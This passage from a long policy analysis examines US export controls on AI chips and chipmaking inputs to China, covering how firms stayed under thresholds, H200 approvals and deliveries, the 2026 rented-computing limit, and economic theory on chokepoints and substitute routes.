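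Nvidia's top lawyer told a congressional committee that the Commerce Department showed the company a draft of these conditions, and that Nvidia passed it to Alibaba and ByteDance, which returned edits. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* adds that it is not publicly known whether the department accepted any of the edits.

### What Washington approved and what arrived

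From December 2025 through May 2026, the US approved the export of 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips to China, out of 3.4 million that exporters had applied to ship. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures in November. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips.

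About 26 per cent of the requested chips were approved, close to the fifth assumed in the model. The prices that Del Sozzo and colleagues used imply that an H200 costs about 3.3 times as much as an H20. If only 26 per cent of H200 sales go through, the seller takes in about 0.86 times what it would from freely sold H20s. By this estimate, the H20 would still have brought in more revenue if Washington had not restricted it and Chinese customers had kept buying it. The comparison is rough because exporters may well have requested more chips than they expected to get.

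Far fewer chips arrived than the government approved. Nvidia had hoped to start by shipping 40,000 to 80,000 H200s before the Lunar New Year in February. By May about ten companies had permission to buy them, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

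By then Beijing was the main obstacle. China's government wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, and it set up its own licensing system. In August it let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's American allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. The American rule, by contrast, eases sales only to users in China and Macau, and keeps a presumption of denial for the foreign branches of Chinese firms. Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China, is nearly the only place that satisfies both governments. *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* (Republic World) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there in November and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000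 each.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, covering the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number approved. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have been worth six or seven times as much, so Nvidia had not booked most of them as sales in that quarter. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping these products to China and gave no reason.

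Even these few sales have raised doubts about whether the conditions work. In November Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army had bought H200s a month earlier despite being on a US blacklist.

### Working as written, or failing its purpose

One interpretation is that the threshold worked. BIS specified which chips needed a licence, and Nvidia sold chips that did not need one. Chinese customers got H20s, which have a seventh of the computing speed of the H100s they would have bought without the rule. On this reading, the weaker chip is the effect of the control, and there is no more reason to complain about it than about drivers who stay just under the speed limit.

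One objection is that the chip rules exist to hold back Chinese AI, so if a chip just below the threshold does nearly everything that a banned chip does, the rule has cost American firms money and gained nothing. This objection seems decisive for the A800 and H800, because BIS itself judged them nearly as good for training as the chips they replaced. The H20 is a harder case, because using it is a real handicap for training but almost none for serving a model to users, and laboratories now need a great deal of computing power for both. The regulators who set the 2023 limits evidently had training in mind.

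When BIS approves an H200 export to China, the rule is working as written, but its aim has changed. The Commerce Department now rations chips of that class instead of trying to keep them out of China.

### The argument over selling

Nvidia argues that a ban protects its Chinese rivals. It says that if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the money and experience to improve its position, first in China and then abroad. If they can buy American chips, their programmers will keep writing for CUDA and the United States will keep some influence over them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an earnings call in 2025 that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He accepts that there must be limits.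 In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. His position adds a rule about quantity to the sliding scale. BIS had accepted part of Nvidia's argument in 2023, when it said that the controls might open gaps for Chinese suppliers to fill.

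Critics reply that Huawei is much weaker than Nvidia suggests. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations after the December 2025 announcement, notes that Huawei does not plan to make a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. Researchers at DeepSeek put the performance of Huawei's best chip at 60 per cent of an H100's. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Divided equally among four companies, they would let each build a data centre almost three times the size of xAI's in Memphis.

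Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, disputes the dependence argument. He wrote in January that China will build its own chip industry whatever America does, and that chips sold to it in the meantime are "a big boost". Both men have money at stake, since Huang sells the chips and Amodei's company competes with the laboratories that would use them.

Beijing's conduct supports Amodei on this point. It has left 600,000 good chips in Hong Kong while Chinese companies are short of computing power, so it is not letting itself become dependent on American chips. McGuire had explained China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get a better chip. That was reasonable at the time, but China was then offered a better chip and restricted that too. Nvidia's supporters can answer that Beijing would hardly ration H200s unless it thought they would hurt Chinese chipmakers, as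 Huang says they would. Perhaps both sides are right, and American chips would slow Huawei but Beijing will not let in enough of them to do so.

Moolenaar has proposed a different limit, set just above the best chip that China can make at scale, so that a product designed to the limit would give buyers little they could not get at home. This would remove most of the harm from each sub-threshold chip, but it would not restrict how many China imports, and large numbers of chips no better than China's own would still add to its total computing power. Moolenaar himself argued five months later that "aggregate computing power" matters more than the efficiency of each chip, in a letter about the H200 quoted in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

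### How much frontier work the permitted chips support

Much of the disagreement is about whether a laboratory could train and run a leading model using only permitted chips, and how much more that would cost. The chips' computing speed gives a first estimate.

| Chip | What the maker cut | What the chip kept | Number needed to match the speed of 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | link speed, by a third | the A100's speed and memory | 3,170 |
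| H800 | link speed, by more than half | the H100's speed and memory | 1,000 |
| H20 | 85 per cent of the H100's calculating speed | fast links, faster memory | 6,682 |
| H200 | nothing | everything | 1,000 |
| MI325X | nothing | everything | 757 |

A laboratory with H800s had frontier chips for the time, with slightly slower links between them. One with H20s needed almost seven times as many chips to match H100s and, at 400 watts per chip against 700 for the H100, nearly four times the electricity. A frontier training run is still possible with H20s but very expensive, and linking so many chips causes losses that the table leaves out. The H200 has no per-chip disadvantage against the H100, but it still trails Nvidia's newer generations.

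The number of H200s matters more than their quality. McGuire's middle estimate is that Huawei will make a million AI chips in 2026. If each is worth 0.6 of an H100, which is generous because he expects half of them to be weaker than Huawei's current best chip, the total is 600,000 H100-equivalents. The 879,000 approved H200s would be about one and a half times that, while the 80,000 to 96,000 that Nvidia seems to have sold in the autumn quarter are about 15 per cent of it. The critics were right that Washington offered a large number of chips, but the effect so far has been modest, mainly because of Beijing.

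The behaviour of Chinese companies also suggests that the 2023 threshold hurt them, and that the controls failed because of poor enforcement and access to rented machines abroad. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Tencent's president said that the November 2026 rule on rented computing "sets everyone back in China". Companies that could comfortably do frontier work on permitted chips would have less reason to use banned chips or worry about the rule. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a laboratory that can get Blackwells will prefer them for cost alone, even if a large number of H20s would have done the job.

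## Staying below other thresholds: memory, chipmaking tools, foundry orders and rented computing

Buyers can also stay below a threshold, as Nvidia did as a seller, when a rule depends on what the buyer makes. Since October 2022 a supplier has needed a licence to sell American chipmaking tools to a Chinese factory if the supplier knows the factory makes chips at or beyond certain limits. The limits were a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less for DRAM, a computer's working memory, 128 layers or more for flash storage, and a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better for the logic chips that do the calculating. Factories above and below these limits can use the same etching machine, so whether a sale needs a licence can depend on how the buyer describes its factory.

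### Memory: the 18-nanometre line and the 128th layer

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a chip's repeating pattern, and a smaller one means more memory per wafer. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, had described one of its processes as 17 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules* relays a DigiTimes report that the company then told US authorities the process was closer to 18.5 nanometres. CXMT had a strong reason to say so, because its first plant in Hefei was nearly full at 100,000 wafers a month and it wanted tools from ASML, Applied Materials and KLA for an extension. TechPowerUp's *CXMT Starts 18.5 nm DRAM Production* (2024) described the new figure as technical compliance, but that account also comes from DigiTimes, so the story has only one source.

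If it is true, CXMT was not necessarily lying, because half-pitch turned out to be a poor measure. The industry's road map takes the area of a memory cell to be six times the square of its half-pitch, so an 18-nanometre half-pitch corresponds to a cell of 0.00194 square micrometres. CXMT's next process, G4, is supposedly a 16-nanometre one. Teardown figures posted on the forum SemiWiki give its cell as 0.0020 square micrometres, which by the same formula means a half-pitch of 18.3 nanometres. Jeongdong Choe of the analysis firm TechInsights measured the smallest half-pitch on G4 at 14.8 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The same chip is therefore a 14.8-, 16- or 18.3-nanometre one depending on what is measured, and only the 18.3 figure puts it outside the limit.

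BIS ran into the same problem. In December 2024 it replaced the half-pitch with the road map's figures for cell area and density. Six weeks later it changed both figures. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the road map described a theoretical model, not the memory that factories make.

| | Cell area, square micrometres | Density, gigabits per square millimetre |
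|---|---|---|
| Limit of December 2024 | below 0.0019 | above 0.288 |
| Limit of January 2025 | below 0.0026 | above 0.20 |
| CXMT's G4 process | 0.0020 | 0.239 |
| CXMT's older G3 process | about 0.0025 | no figure |

G4 was outside the December limits on both measures but inside the January limits on both. The G3 figure is derived from the same teardown, which found that CXMT had shrunk the cell by 20 per cent between G3 and G4. BIS did not name CXMT, but the limit of 0.0026 is just wide enough to include a cell of 0.0025, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) concluded that the new rule covered all of the company's processes, and reported that American suppliers began withdrawing staff from its factories in mid-February.

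By then CXMT had been able to buy tools for more than two years. TrendForce expected CXMT's output to suffer, but in the second quarter of 2026 the company had 9.5 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue and was building more factories. High memory prices explain part of this, since its gross margin of 85 per cent can't have come from volume alone.

The Tom's Hardware article *China's memory maker CXMT reportedly violates U.S. export rules* repeated a charge by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT had openly broken the rules by presenting an 18-nanometre device at a conference. The charge is imprecise, because the rules restrict what suppliers may sell to CXMT, and CXMT does not break American law by inventing a denser memory cell. It would face legal trouble if it had given BIS false figures to obtain tools.

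Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the leading Chinese maker of flash storage, gained much less from staying under its limit. In October 2023, Han and Shen reported in *Yangtze Memory develops 120-layer NAND flash, sources say* that YMTC had developed a 120-layer product as a "secret weapon" against the 128-layer limit. But YMTC was on the Entity List, so its suppliers needed a licence regardless of how many layers its chips had. TechPowerUp reported that YMTC was still waiting for American approval to expand production of the 120-layer chips.

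Later evidence about YMTC is ambiguous. TechInsights examined a chip with 70 fewer layers than the company's previous generation, which had 232. This could be another retreat towards the limit, although some 160 layers is still well above it. A move to Chinese tools, which TechInsights mentioned as a rumour, would explain the drop just as well. It is also unclear what counts as a layer when a manufacturer bonds two wafers together. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC Preps Next-Gen Xtacking 4.0 NAND Tech*, there seems to be no formal limit on stacking wafers in this way.

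### Chipmaking tools just outside the specification

Export controls on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines set thresholds for the smallest feature a machine can print and for its overlay, which is the error in placing one layer of a chip on top of another. In 2023 the Dutch government began to require licences for ASML's DUV machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better, starting with the NXT:2000i. Two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, fell just outside this limit. A factory can make advanced chips with them by printing the same layer several times, at a higher cost. In October 2023 BIS moved its own limit to 2.4 nanometres for Chinese factories making advanced chips, which covered both models, and the Dutch government took over their licensing in September 2024.

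Unlike Nvidia, ASML had been selling both models for years before the threshold was set, and it kept selling them where it could. Its Chinese customers may have been deliberately buying just below the threshold, but the evidence is indirect. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* reports that China once accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's system sales, but a factory making ordinary car chips would order the same machines as one planning to use them for more advanced chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA took in a combined $19 billion from China in their 2025 fiscal years, and Applied Materials estimated that the restrictions had cumulatively closed off a little over a fifth of the Chinese market. So most of what Chinese factories wanted was permitted, but these totals don't show how close it was to the threshold.

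A buyer can also purchase a machine that falls below a limit and then upgrade it past that limit. In January 2025 BIS added controls on parts, software and know-how that improve the resolution or overlay of DUV machines, including items not specially designed for those machines. It cited no factory that had upgraded a machine this way. The change makes sense as a precaution, because a limit on a machine's specifications does little if the customer can later improve them with a service kit.

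### Designs that a foundry may accept

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, uses American tools, so BIS's thresholds apply to the chips it makes for Chinese designers. Like Nvidia, some of those designers brought their chips under the thresholds. In November 2022 the press reported that the Shanghai company Biren had lowered the advertised link speed of its best chip to just under the limit of 600 gigabytes a second then in force, a change that showed in its published specifications. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in June 2024 that two other Chinese companies, MetaX and Enflame, had sent TSMC weaker designs in late 2023, after BIS tightened the thresholds.

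These companies did weaken their chips, but BIS worried more about customers who only pretended to. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and even with the file it may not be able to work out how fast the finished product will be. In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. That left them with no guidance on smaller chips, and BIS later conceded that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance threshold. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,824, and a chip with the same ratio would reach the 4,800 threshold with about 24 billion.

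BIS also gave a hypothetical example of how a customer might exploit the warning sign, by ordering a die with just under 50 billion transistors and then hiring a packaging company to combine it with others into a product above the threshold. In the known case, which was of a different kind, analysts found TSMC silicon inside a Huawei AI processor in October 2024. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo, whose order matched the silicon. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

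In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better, BIS now presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless one of these conditions applies:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised", which at first meant mainly that it was based in Taiwan or an allied country and agreed to report through the foundry.
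- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, presumably because ordinary processors will keep growing.

The number of transistors is a worse measure of what concerns BIS than TPP, but a foundry can check it. The legal count is also hard to manipulate. It is the die area multiplied by the greatest number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, so idle silicon counts in full. Under the performance-density rule, by contrast, a designer gains by leaving silicon idle, as Nvidia did with the H20.

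### Rented computing: a limit on a total

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as Chinese companies rented access there to chips they could not buy at home. "Routes to frontier AI under the chip controls" covers how much computing power China rents abroad.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits total computing power, whereas earlier thresholds applied to individual products. A licence is required when a data centre gives companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips concerned. That comes to 758 H100s or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks. xAI's Memphis cluster is about 130 times as large. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that each customer could have obtained without a licence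 under the unenforced January 2025 rule.

An aggregate limit creates the same kind of notch as a limit on a chip. An operator that supplies Chinese customers with 12.1 million TPP needs a licence to buy more hardware, but one that supplies 11.9 million doesn't, so some operators will presumably stop just short of the limit. This weakens the controls less than the H800 did, because a customer held below 12 million TPP gets less computing power, which is what BIS is trying to limit. But TPP doesn't count memory, so an operator could still offer customers more memory within the limit by replacing H100s with H200s.

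Splitting up a total makes it easier to stay under a limit, and much of the rule deals with such splitting. BIS counts data centres as one if they are linked, even only digitally, and share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The provision should work better against training models than against serving them to users. Chips that train one large model have to exchange results constantly, so their sites would be linked almost by definition. To serve a finished model, a company can put copies in several unconnected sites, each of which would have its own limit of 12 million.

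The ownership provisions address attempts to stay under the limit by dividing computing among several companies. The limit covers customers whose ultimate parent is in China, and the seller has to obtain evidence that the data centre has checked who owns or controls its customers. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs." Huawei's sale of Honor freed Honor from a control that applied to named companies, but it would not have avoided this limit, because Honor's headquarters stayed in China. The harder case is a new company abroad that has a Chinese owner several layers up or acts for a Chinese client. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers who train models for, or provide them to, a company in a restricted country.

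Under a further provision, an operator that takes on Chinese customers after delivery and passes the limit needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips lawfully from someone else. Under another, if a data centre refuses to describe its checks, the law presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. Both provisions address a weakness in any rule that depends on a seller's knowledge, because a seller may prefer not to find out.

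The rule is two weeks old and there are no known cases of avoidance yet, so all of this is inference about incentives. But the rule has visible gaps. As written, it does not apply to computing that a Chinese company rents from a data centre inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided the operator files a report, and a regulator would have to look inside the data centre to confirm that the systems do nothing else.

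BIS tightened two related routes at the same time. Exports to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries it added now need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports monthly. For foundry orders, National Law Review (2026) explains that attestations about transistor counts no longer rebut the presumption if the designer or its parent is based in one of those five countries or in others on a list that includes China. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised. The 30-billion-transistor threshold therefore no longer helps the companies most likely to stay below it, only those BIS worries about less.

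### Choosing between kinds of threshold

The rules described so far differ in how a company can lawfully stay outside them and in how much a seller has to find out before selling.

| Form of rule | Example | Lawful way to stay outside it | What the seller must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 128 layers of flash | make 120 | the number |
| Two numbers, both required | chip speed and link speed, 2022 | lower the one that buyers miss least | both numbers |
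| Several tests, any one sufficient | speed or density, 2023 | satisfy none of them, as the H20 did | all the numbers |
| A total | 12 million TPP, 2026 | supply less, or from unconnected sites | who the customers are and who owns them |
| A presumption | foundry orders, 2025 | rebut it through a trusted designer or packager | whom BIS trusts |
| Case-by-case review | the H200, 2026 | none, short of persuading officials | what officials will accept |

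Adding a second measure to a rule makes it stricter only if exceeding that measure is enough by itself to trigger the control. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* criticised the 2022 chip rule for covering only chips that exceeded both of its limits, which made it weaker than the speed limit alone would have been.

Companies ask for the certainty of a single number. BIS said it wrote the January 2025 rule in response to requests for more guidance and wanted to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules". The rule combines a bright line with a list of trusted companies. The first list had 33 chip designers, nearly all of them large, and 24 packaging companies. A new designer outside the favoured countries might have a harmless product and still have to find a listed packager, apply for approval or seek a licence. BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year as a result. A notice in the Federal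 Register moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April 2026 to the end of December.

Data centre operators have had even less certainty. BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sales to foreign branches of Chinese companies need a licence, but added that bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had. In November BIS declared that its 2023 rule had always covered rented computing if a Chinese company used more than half of the capacity. Holland & Knight notes that BIS told companies that had violated this reading to report themselves, which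 may include operators that followed the earlier published advice in good faith. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about these past arrangements contestable.

Uncertainty is somewhat useful to a regulator, because a company that cannot tell where the legal limit is will keep further away from it. But lawful customers lose business as a result, and some may turn to suppliers outside American control.

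The best form of rule probably depends on how many companies have to apply it. Very few foundries can make advanced chips, so BIS can place a presumption on them, read their quarterly reports and expect them to know their customers. Data centres are far more numerous, and their customers change from month to month. Data centres that already supplied Chinese customers above the 12 million limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, or face restrictions on future exports.

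## Why several routes to the same technology weaken a control

Even if sellers cannot get around a threshold with products just below it, the control restricts only the item it describes. A Chinese laboratory wants a trained model, or a service that runs one, and will accept any combination of chips, memory, networking and software that provides it at a bearable price. Whether a BIS ban on one component holds the laboratory back depends on how many other ways there are to perform that component's function, and how much worse they are.

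### Technologies as combinations

Several economists have argued that inventors build new technologies mostly out of old ones. W. Brian Arthur's essay *Where Darwin doesn’t fit* (2009) gives the example of the Global Positioning System, which combines satellites, computing chips, radio receivers, transmitters and atomic clocks. Even a newly harnessed effect needs existing parts. Radar relies on metal objects reflecting radio waves, but engineers needed transmitters and receivers to use that effect. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of Arthur's book *The Nature of Technology*, inventors start from a need and combine existing parts until they meet it. If so, when a government cuts off access to one part, inventors will look for others.

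Inventors looking for another route have many untried combinations of known parts to explore. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes the Patent Office assigns to classify what is new in each invention. About 60 per cent of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used. New codes have appeared much more slowly since about 1870, so inventors have mostly been recombining known parts, and they have tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations. However, these figures cover inventions of every kind and don't show whether any particular part has a substitute.

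*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) treats research like the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. In this model, potential new ideas multiply so fast that their number stops mattering, and growth depends on people's capacity to develop them into usable form.

The model in Jones (2021), *Recipes and Economic Growth*, can be applied to a ban. If a researcher can include or leave out each of 20 ingredients, there are 2²⁰ recipes, a little over a million, and only the best one matters. If recipe quality follows a distribution such as the exponential, the quality of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes. Banning one ingredient halves that number, but the logarithm falls only from 20 log 2 to 19 log 2, so the best remaining recipe is about 5 per cent worse.

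This may be less discouraging for the regulator than it looks, because the calculation treats the quality of each recipe as an independent draw, so no ingredient can be essential. Defenders of export controls dispute this. Jones himself repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are like chicken ice cream.

A firm that leaves a familiar route also takes a risk. *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (Fleming 2001) used patent citations to measure how useful inventions were, and found that new combinations of components were less useful on average but more variable, with more failures and more breakthroughs. Suppose ten teams follow the familiar route and their results are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. The best result will be about 108 on average. If the ten teams instead follow unfamiliar routes, with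 a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20, the best will be about 111. A government that can pay for all ten teams may therefore do as well on the unfamiliar routes, while a company that can afford only one team should expect 80 instead of 100.

According to AcaWiki's summary of Fleming's *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, the results fit the idea that the most effective inventions combine familiar components in very new ways. Engineers who can rearrange parts they already know probably have better odds than those who must learn to use unfamiliar ones.

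### Counting the routes

Suppose a capability requires three functions, say calculation, memory and links between chips, and engineers have four options for each. If every option works with every other, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes.

| What the regulator bans | Options left for each function | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4, 4, 4 | 64 |
| one option for each function (three bans) | 3, 3, 3 | 27 |
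| four options, spread as evenly as possible | 3, 3, 2 | 18 |
| all four options for one function | 4, 4, 0 | 0 |

Four bans can leave 18 routes or none, depending on where the regulator places them. They close every route if they leave some function with no option. With ten functions there would be more than a million routes, and four bans could still close them all. The number of routes is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a control.

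A chokepoint is therefore an input that every workable route needs and that one country or a few allies control. Etching machines meet the first condition, because every chip factory needs them. But if American firms make three of the four suitable models and a Japanese firm makes the fourth, the United States has no chokepoint unless Japan joins in. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a real example. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office judged American limits on chipmaking tools for China ineffective, largely because European and Japanese companies kept selling tools less than two generations behind the best.

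A count of the routes to a technology also has to consider how each product's components are made. *An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists among his principles that every component is itself a technology in miniature. TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so the two count as one option for calculation for anyone TSMC may not supply. A Chinese processor is a separate option only to the extent that its factory can operate without foreign machines.

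An alternative route may also be too expensive. Suppose that a rival needs 1.3 times as many chips with the memory it can still get, that an older manufacturing process makes each chip 1.5 times as expensive, and that slow links double the time the machines need for a job. These penalties multiply, because the rival needs more chips, pays more for each and uses them for longer. The total is 1.3 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.9 times the leader's cost. If each penalty instead applied to a separate cost, and the three costs were equal, the total would be only 1.6 times the leader's.

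A company that rents out computing at market prices can't survive for long at 3.9 times its competitors' costs without a subsidy, but an army that needs a single weapons simulation may hardly care about the extra cost. If the cost of computing halves every two years, this penalty puts the rival almost four years behind the leader in cost.

### Market share and "mirage" chokepoints

Analysts often identify chokepoints by market share. Mark Dallas calls some of these chokepoints "mirages" in *Rethinking Export Controls*, a paper from a 2023–24 Wilson Center fellowship (not the CNAS report of the same title). In his view, a large market share gives leverage only if the supply chain is linear, so that nobody can skip the controlled product, and the end product is necessary for what the target country is trying to achieve. Much of digital technology fails both conditions, because firms build systems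 in several layers from modules joined by standard interfaces. A firm can change one module without disturbing the rest, or pursue the same end in a different layer.

A large market share may not stop foreign firms from finding another route, as happened with satellites. CNAS puts the American share of the world satellite market at about 75 per cent before the United States tightened its export rules in 1998, and at less than half in 2012. Foreign manufacturers had advertised satellites free of American parts, some of which sold for more than their American equivalents.

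A dominant market share does not predict what a control will do, even when it reflects a lack of alternatives. Dallas compares two kinds of product that American suppliers dominate. American technology accounts for over 90 per cent of the market for chip-design software and about 90 per cent for several kinds of deposition machine, which coat wafers with thin films. Huawei depended on the software and on foreign foundries, and suppliers could cut off both quickly. Huawei's revenue fell in 2021 from 891 billion yuan to 636 billion. SMIC, China's leading foundry, already had its machines installed, and nobody could take them back. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled between the third quarters of 2019 and 2022, as Chinese customers who had lost their foreign suppliers turned to it. The worldwide chip shortage must explain part of that growth.

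Dallas expects the positions to reverse in the long run. Huawei could move its engineers into cloud computing and other software-heavy businesses, while SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips on older machines at low yields, and he thought this path would end at 5 nanometres. On his account, what matters is how a supplier and a customer are tied together, which market share does not measure.

His example of a real chokepoint is Google's Android. The Chinese government has blocked nearly all of Google's other products, yet Android ran on 78 per cent of the country's mobile devices. In 2021 Huawei announced its own operating system, which software engineers found to be almost identical to Android. A rival can copy Android's code but not the millions of app developers and users that had built up around it. Huawei later promised a version with no Android code, so this chokepoint may be temporary too.

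### Replacing, redesigning or changing the goal

Dallas complains that most analysts consider only two Chinese responses to a control, evading it or catching up. He lists four others: redesigning products, moving to another layer, using open-source technology and applying skills in new industries. The more useful question for a regulator is what the target has kept. The target may keep the product's design and replace the banned component, keep the function and redesign the product, or give up the function and change its goal.

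In 2023, Huawei replaced a component by putting a chip of its own design, made by SMIC, into the Mate 60 Pro phone. Another substitute is the open-source RISC-V standard, on which designers can base processors without a licence from a Western company. A regulator can respond by controlling what is needed to make the substitute, as BIS has done with chipmaking tools.

A redesign removes the need for the controlled part or any equivalent. During the chip shortage, Tesla rewrote much of its cars' built-in software within weeks to run on chips it could still buy. Dallas mentions a suggestion that Huawei could redo its 5G base stations to work with 28-nanometre chips instead of 14-nanometre ones. Linking many weak computers to do the work of a strong one is also a redesign (see "Earlier cases: Soviet computing and supercomputer controls to 2016"). Tightening the limit on the original part does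 nothing against a redesign, so the regulator has to limit the result instead. Dallas's example of moving to another layer was training models in data centres abroad, where the November 2026 rule now limits total computing power.

Finally, firms may stop pursuing the most advanced chips. Dallas thought that Chinese engineers, denied access to them, might turn to simpler chips for robotics and swarms of military drones. BIS would then have achieved its aim, but the United States might be no safer.

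Whether something is a chokepoint therefore depends on the goal it is meant to block. There are very few routes to making 3-nanometre chips at a competitive price, and one machine may block them all. There are more routes to training a strong language model (see "Routes to frontier AI under the chip controls"), and so many to military power that no single component could be a chokepoint. Officials who defend a control because it blocks a narrow goal and critics who attack it because it fails to block a broad one can both be right.

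### How long a chokepoint lasts

In his Stimson Center essay, Ansgar Baums objects that Washington built its policy on an idea nobody had tested or clearly defined. He traces the idea to articles that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan published at Georgetown University in 2020, and he notes that two Stanford engineers use "choke point" and "leading position" interchangeably. The strict definition above addresses this objection, but it makes the list of chokepoints much shorter.

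His main example for the wider claim that customers soon replace whatever a government withholds is the Mate 60 Pro. Qualcomm was expected to lose 60 million chipset sales in 2024 because Huawei had replaced its chips. But Qualcomm's chips were never a chokepoint in the strict sense, since other firms could design phone processors. SMIC made the replacement on older foreign machines, which would have been much harder to do without. The episode shows that a market leader can lose a large customer quickly, but it is weak evidence about lithography.

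On lithography, Baums relies on ASML executives, who say technological leadership is less durable than policymakers think. They know the business well, but they also have an interest in discouraging limits on their sales. Baums accepts that the chip controls may give the United States a temporary advantage, so much of the disagreement is about how long it will last and what it will cost.

### Inputs with no near substitute

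Market share is more informative when the market is defined narrowly enough. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. As of July 2026, the use of leading AI models scored about 1,150, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. Akimitsu argues that the high scores reflect real bottlenecks, because each of these markets covers a single production step for which buyers have no substitute.

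This only partly answers Dallas. The index counts the sellers of a product, so it does not account for redesigns that avoid the product altogether or for political control over the sellers. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory are in South Korea or the United States. If the two governments act together, the memory is as much a single-source input as ASML's machines, despite its lower score.

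Akimitsu also distinguishes between a rise in a material's price and the loss of its supply. If a material makes up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise adds only 0.9 per cent to that cost, but a factory that cannot get the material makes no chips. Gallium is such a material, and China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply. In 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States, so it too has a chokepoint it can use.

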